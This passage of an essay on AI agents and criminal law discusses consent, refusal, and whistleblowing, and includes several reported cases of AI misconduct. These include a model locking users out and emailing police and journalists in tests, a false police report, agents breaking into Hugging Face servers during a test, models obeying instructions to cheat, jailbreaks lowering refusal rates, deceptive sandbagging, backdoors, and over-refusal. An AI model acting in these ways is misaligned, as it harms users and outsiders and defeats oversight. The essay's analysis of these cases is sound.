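False claims of consent are easier to make. Suppose the woman tells her agent that her former boyfriend is happy for the picture to appear. If 95% of users who have consent would say so, and 50% of those without it would too, her assurance reduces the chance that he has not agreed from 57% to 41%. A message from him agreeing to the album would be much better evidence. If such a message were a hundred times as likely to exist when he had agreed as when he had not, it would reduce the chance from 57% to about 1.3%, below the threshold.

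Agents may not look for that better evidence if the user supplies something convenient. In ScrapeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 opened robots.txt on every prohibited site when the prompt gave only links. When the prompt also contained the text and a strong legal warning, it opened the file on 1.6% of those sites. Imperial and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this by pasting in false terms. The text in their experiment was genuine, so they did not measure how often a forgery would succeed.

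An agent also can't always check a claim of consent independently. A user with access to the right account can forge a message, and if the agent contacts the former boyfriend, it may reveal private information about the user.

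## What should an agent do with an unlawful task, and what do agents do now?

An agent that expects its next step to be an offence can refuse, ask a question, do only the lawful part of the job, stop and reverse what it has done, alert the user's organisation or report the user to an outsider. The right choice depends mainly on how sure the agent is, how serious the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it.

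### From a question to a police report

Asking the user works best when one missing fact decides the matter and the user can supply it. The householder's agent could ask whether the camera should record sound and whether everyone who will be in the room has agreed. Asking takes a few seconds, and the answer also shows whether the householder wants a recording at all. A question is much less useful with the man and his former partner. She has already made clear in her email whether she wants to hear from him, so asking him would mostly invite him to make something up.

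Much of the woman's album is lawful, so the agent can publish the other pictures and leave out the nude one, as long as it tells her. If it drops the picture silently, she may assume the upload failed and add it herself. Anthropic addresses this in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude either to do its best or to make clear where it is holding back. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means doing worse work on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

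The agent should decline the man's task because it has no lawful part worth doing. A single polite message might not be an offence, but he told the agent to get her to agree to meet, and she had already refused all contact.

A good refusal states the fact it is based on. "She has asked you not to contact her, so I won't write to her" is better than "I can't help with that", because the man can correct the agent if she has since changed her mind. Anthropic requires Claude to be open about the fact that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector", but lets it keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent. That exception makes sense for the user whose four errands looked like preparation for stalking, since an explanation would show him which errand to give to another agent.

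Stopping midway is harder to do well. If the man's agent notices the problem only when she blocks him, it can refuse to open a new account, but it can't take back the messages she has already read. An agent that has already published the nude picture can take it down, which limits the harm, but the offence has probably still been committed.

The microphone is the trickiest of the three cases. The agent should switch it off, which is plainly right and easy to reverse. But it should leave the week's audio alone and tell the householder what the files contain, because deleting them is hard to reverse and the cleaner may need them as evidence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists similar considerations for an agent's side effects, including avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises.

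An agent can alert the user's organisation only if there is one, and none of the three private users has an employer with a legitimate reason to know about the task. If the householder were instead an employee of a company that lets furnished flats, and the microphone were in a guest's living room, an agent deployed by the company could notify its compliance officer, provided the company had set up a channel for this.

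Reporting to the police or the press is the most drastic response, and models have tried it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, described tests in which the model came across serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

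False reports could far outnumber correct ones, which supports that caution. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a serious crime, and an agent flags 99% of those tasks and 1% of innocent ones. If it reported every task it flagged, then in a million tasks it would report 99 crimes and 9,999 innocent tasks, so about 99% of its reports would be false. Even if it flagged only one innocent task in 10,000, about half of its reports would be false. The nonprofits suing the AI companies cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

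The agent can instead pass a suspected threat to life to trained staff at the company that runs it. This takes some time, and staff would have to read a user's private conversation. But they can check the agent's statistical guess against the evidence before anyone calls the police, who may send an armed officer to someone's home.

### A duty to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would make some of these choices a design requirement. The agent must refuse illegal orders and must not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They write that it stays loyal to the people who direct it, "but only within the bounds of the law".

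If a nephew tells his agent to rob his aunt, the ban on illegal orders would stop it. The ban on illegal means would stop the agent from robbing her when he only asks it to make money, and it would stop the householder's agent too. The second ban is more valuable for criminal law because it prevents events for which there may be nobody to convict.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and have no legal limits built in. A human henchman may refuse an order because he fears prison, but software has no such fear, and training it to be loyal could make it more obedient than any person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry most about governments using AI henchmen. A tax authority's agents could pick political opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision, and investigators' agents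 could hack into citizens' devices without a warrant.

Lawsuits after the event are a weak remedy against government officials because of official immunity. Private companies are easier to sue, but they insure themselves against claims. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the workshop on law-following AI doubted that insurers would push AI companies towards safer behaviour, because insurance doesn't seem to have improved cybersecurity much.

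O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would start by requiring agents to obey a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, because making an agent obey every law that binds a person would be impracticable. Congress could withhold funding for government AI agents until officials prove, by a specified test, that the agents obey those laws. They take no firm position on agents for private users, because they think police and civil courts can deal with most of the harm.

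That leaves all three running examples outside the firm part of the proposal and relies on the courts where they are weakest. If the householder never thought about sound and the company never thought about this living room, the police may have nobody to charge. The case for giving private agents a duty to refuse illegal means therefore seems stronger than O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan allow, at least for offences that injure outsiders such as the cleaner.

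Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will meet such a duty. Its compliance might be performative, or somebody might have trained a backdoor into it, so that a secret phrase switches off its limits.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies already give their models something like this duty, though no law requires them to.

OpenAI's version is in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 edition included a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws", which covered "directly taking illegal actions" as well as producing illegal content (Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

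Each instruction in the Spec has a level of authority. Rules at the top level, called "root", bind the model whatever a developer or user tells it. OpenAI (2025) listed lawbreaking, physical harm and catastrophic risks among the things root rules mostly exist to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found that the new one puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". He thinks the change is bad because it plays down physical harm, but the new emphasis is exactly right for the album and the microphone.

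Two additions apply to problems from earlier sections. GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which would cover an agent that hires a courier to deliver a letter it may not send itself. GPT must also "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July entered real servers while taking a test.

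OpenAI also loosened its rule on controlling side effects, which used to be at the root level and which a user can now explicitly waive. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports consulting Claude Opus and getting the answer that it makes no practical difference. The ban on breaking the law is still at the root level, so a householder who tells the agent not to worry about side effects has not waived the cleaner's rights.

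Anthropic relies more on judgment. In a passage Lawfare quotes, it compares Claude to a building contractor, who follows the customer's wishes unless that would mean breaking the safety rules that protect other people. Claude may also turn down instructions it considers unethical, even Anthropic's own if they are bad enough.

The two approaches lead to different actions when the law and ethics conflict. Suppose the woman lives in a country with no law against publishing intimate images. An agent that only followed the law would post the picture, but one that followed the contractor's principle would probably still leave it out, because publishing it would hurt the man in it just as badly. Conversely, if an old statute forbids a harmless act, an agent that used ethical judgment alone might do it anyway.

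O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as a source of limits because elected legislatures make it, it is written down in a fairly small number of authoritative places, and courts can settle what it means. OpenAI has a related worry that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". These are good reasons for using the law as a minimum but much weaker reasons for requiring nothing more, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan agree that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour.

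### What happens when people ask machines to cheat

The best evidence on how people use this kind of delegation comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature* based on 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the roll of a die and reported the number, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, in one of three ways:

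- They wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2".
- They chose the examples that would train the machine, taken from people who had been more or less honest.
- They set a goal, by moving a control between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. About 75% were honest when they delegated by giving explicit rules, and fewer were when they chose the training examples. When they only had to set a goal, between 12% and 16% were honest. The pattern was similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

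The researchers' explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to ask for one. This should worry prosecutors, because a control set to "profit" is much weaker evidence of purpose than an explicit rule. The interface that makes people most willing to cheat also best hides their intention. A developer could counter both effects by having the agent describe the dishonest step in plain words and ask the user to approve it first.

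In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to human agents and to language models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were more likely to obey when told to cheat fully. They did so in roughly 60% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for human agents. One task involved under-reporting income for tax, which is closer to a real offence than lying about a die roll.

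Adding a prohibition to the prompt reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. A ban on the exact form of dishonesty, placed in the user's message, worked best. This limits its usefulness, since a user who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add one. The models tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The finding about people is probably less dated.

### How often do agents refuse crimes?

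*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, tested models on more serious misconduct than cheating at dice. Its 110 basic tasks were openly malicious, in categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and took several steps with simulated tools. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of them, GPT-4o about 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%. Adding a standard jailbreak, a block of text written to get past a model's safeguards, cut Claude's refusal rate to about 17% and GPT-4o's to about 14%.

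A year later, refusal still depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reported that the model refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same model refused about 78% of requests for things like malware and software for monitoring people without their consent. When it operated a computer through the screen, it refused about 88% of harmful tasks, which included surveillance and collecting personal data.

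The Claude Code test also measured over-refusal. Opus 4.5 helped with about 93% of requests that were harmless or had both good and bad uses. Those requests were chosen to be difficult, so an ordinary programmer would see far fewer refusals. Over-refusal can still be dangerous in some jobs. The workshop's example is an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it.

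These tests mostly use requests that are obviously bad, unlike those in the three running examples. The man asked for a meeting, the woman asked for an album, and the householder asked the agent to keep watch. An agent could refuse every malicious coding request and still switch on the microphone. The copying test in the previous section is closer to these examples because the task sounded innocent, and GPT-5.2 usually ignored the prohibitions in that test.

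A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour either. *SpecEval* (2025) used other models as judges to check 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published guidelines, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. OpenAI has since released its own test suite for the Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, but admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition, and a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason and then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

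### Objections to agents that follow the law

One objection is that automatic compliance would remove the leeway people now have when officials enforce laws selectively. The workshop's example was replacing selective enforcement of Europe's data protection law with automatic monitoring of the whole internet.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws, and a short list of core offences would exclude most petty rules. An agent's refusal is also milder than enforcement, because the user can still take the risk and do the act personally. That argument will weaken as agents become the normal way to send a message or make a booking. A user whose agent won't book a hotel room can phone the hotel today, but that may not be possible in ten years.

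Unjust laws are a more serious problem. Where insulting the ruler is a crime, a law-following agent would refuse to publish a critic's essay. The appeal to democratic legitimacy doesn't work in a country without democracy. Restricting the duty to laws that protect people's basic interests would help, but someone would have to decide which laws those are, which is the kind of moral judgment the proposal was meant to avoid. That judgment may be tolerable, because almost every legal system forbids theft, threats and violence. A developer could build in those prohibitions everywhere without also requiring agents to obey every censorship law.

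Agents may also refuse some groups more than others, like the agent in the previous section that learned to treat men's requests as riskier. In some legal systems this could be unlawful even if nobody intended it, because a rule that looks neutral can count as discrimination if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Developers can test for this by submitting the same request many times and changing only the details that suggest who the user is. Equal refusal rates are not enough by themselves, because an agent could refuse two groups equally often but be wrong about one much more often.

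Finally, an agent that remembers every errand so that it can spot a stalker also monitors its innocent users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) already tell users that the company monitors use and enforces its rules, with privacy safeguards. No design gives the user both complete privacy and complete proof. Checking each task on the user's own device and keeping no record would limit the intrusion, but it would also leave no log that might clear an innocent user, such as the householder who never mentioned sound.

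### Does a refusal change who is liable?

Suppose the man's agent tells him that his former partner has asked for no contact and has blocked him, and that more messages may be harassment. If he clicks "continue anyway", he can no longer claim that he didn't know she objected. If the offence requires recklessness, his click may be the prosecution's best evidence.

How much a warning proves depends on its content. A notice that "AI can make mistakes", shown before every task, gives the user no information about the particular task. A refusal doesn't prove that the task was unlawful, because agents refuse lawful tasks too. A user who overrides a warning he honestly believes to be wrong may still lack the guilty mind, particularly if the same agent has refused ten harmless requests that week. Over-refusal is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one, because it makes every warning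 weaker evidence of what the user knew.

An agent's refusal doesn't necessarily protect the user from liability either. If the nephew orders his agent to take the $5,000 and it declines, there is no theft. But under section 5.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits an attempt if he does anything with the purpose of causing a criminal result without further conduct on his part. Pressing enter fits that description if the nephew expected the agent to do the rest. Solicitation fits less well, because the Code defines it as encouraging "another person" to commit a crime.

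If the agent complies without objecting, the user might argue that he took its silence as a sign that the task was legal. That argument will rarely work, because the Code excuses mistakes about the law in only a few situations, such as reasonable reliance on an official statement that later turns out to be wrong, and an AI company's product is not an official source. OpenAI warns in its usage policies that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". A mistake about the facts, however, might be a defence, for example if the agent assured the woman that her former boyfriend had agreed to the album and she reasonably believed it.

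A developer faces legal risk from failures it knows about. If a company's own tests show that its agent will keep writing to someone who has blocked the user, the company can't easily call those messages unforeseeable. Its published rules can also be used against it, because they show that it recognised the danger and thought a safeguard was feasible. If it advertised those rules as a description of what the product does, it may also face the kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

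A test result alone is still far from enough to convict a company. A refusal rate of 78% shows that the company knew some bad requests would get through, but every safeguard lets some through, and for recklessness the risk must be unjustifiable as well as known. A specific warning, as in Knoller's case, would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the company had a workable fix and shipped the agent without it.

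Using test results this way would strengthen the incentive for companies not to look for dangers. American evidence law deals with a similar problem by generally barring claimants from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, partly so that people aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule doesn't protect test results from before the harm. Legislators could remove much of the incentive not to test by making the tests compulsory, so that a missing result would itself be a breach.
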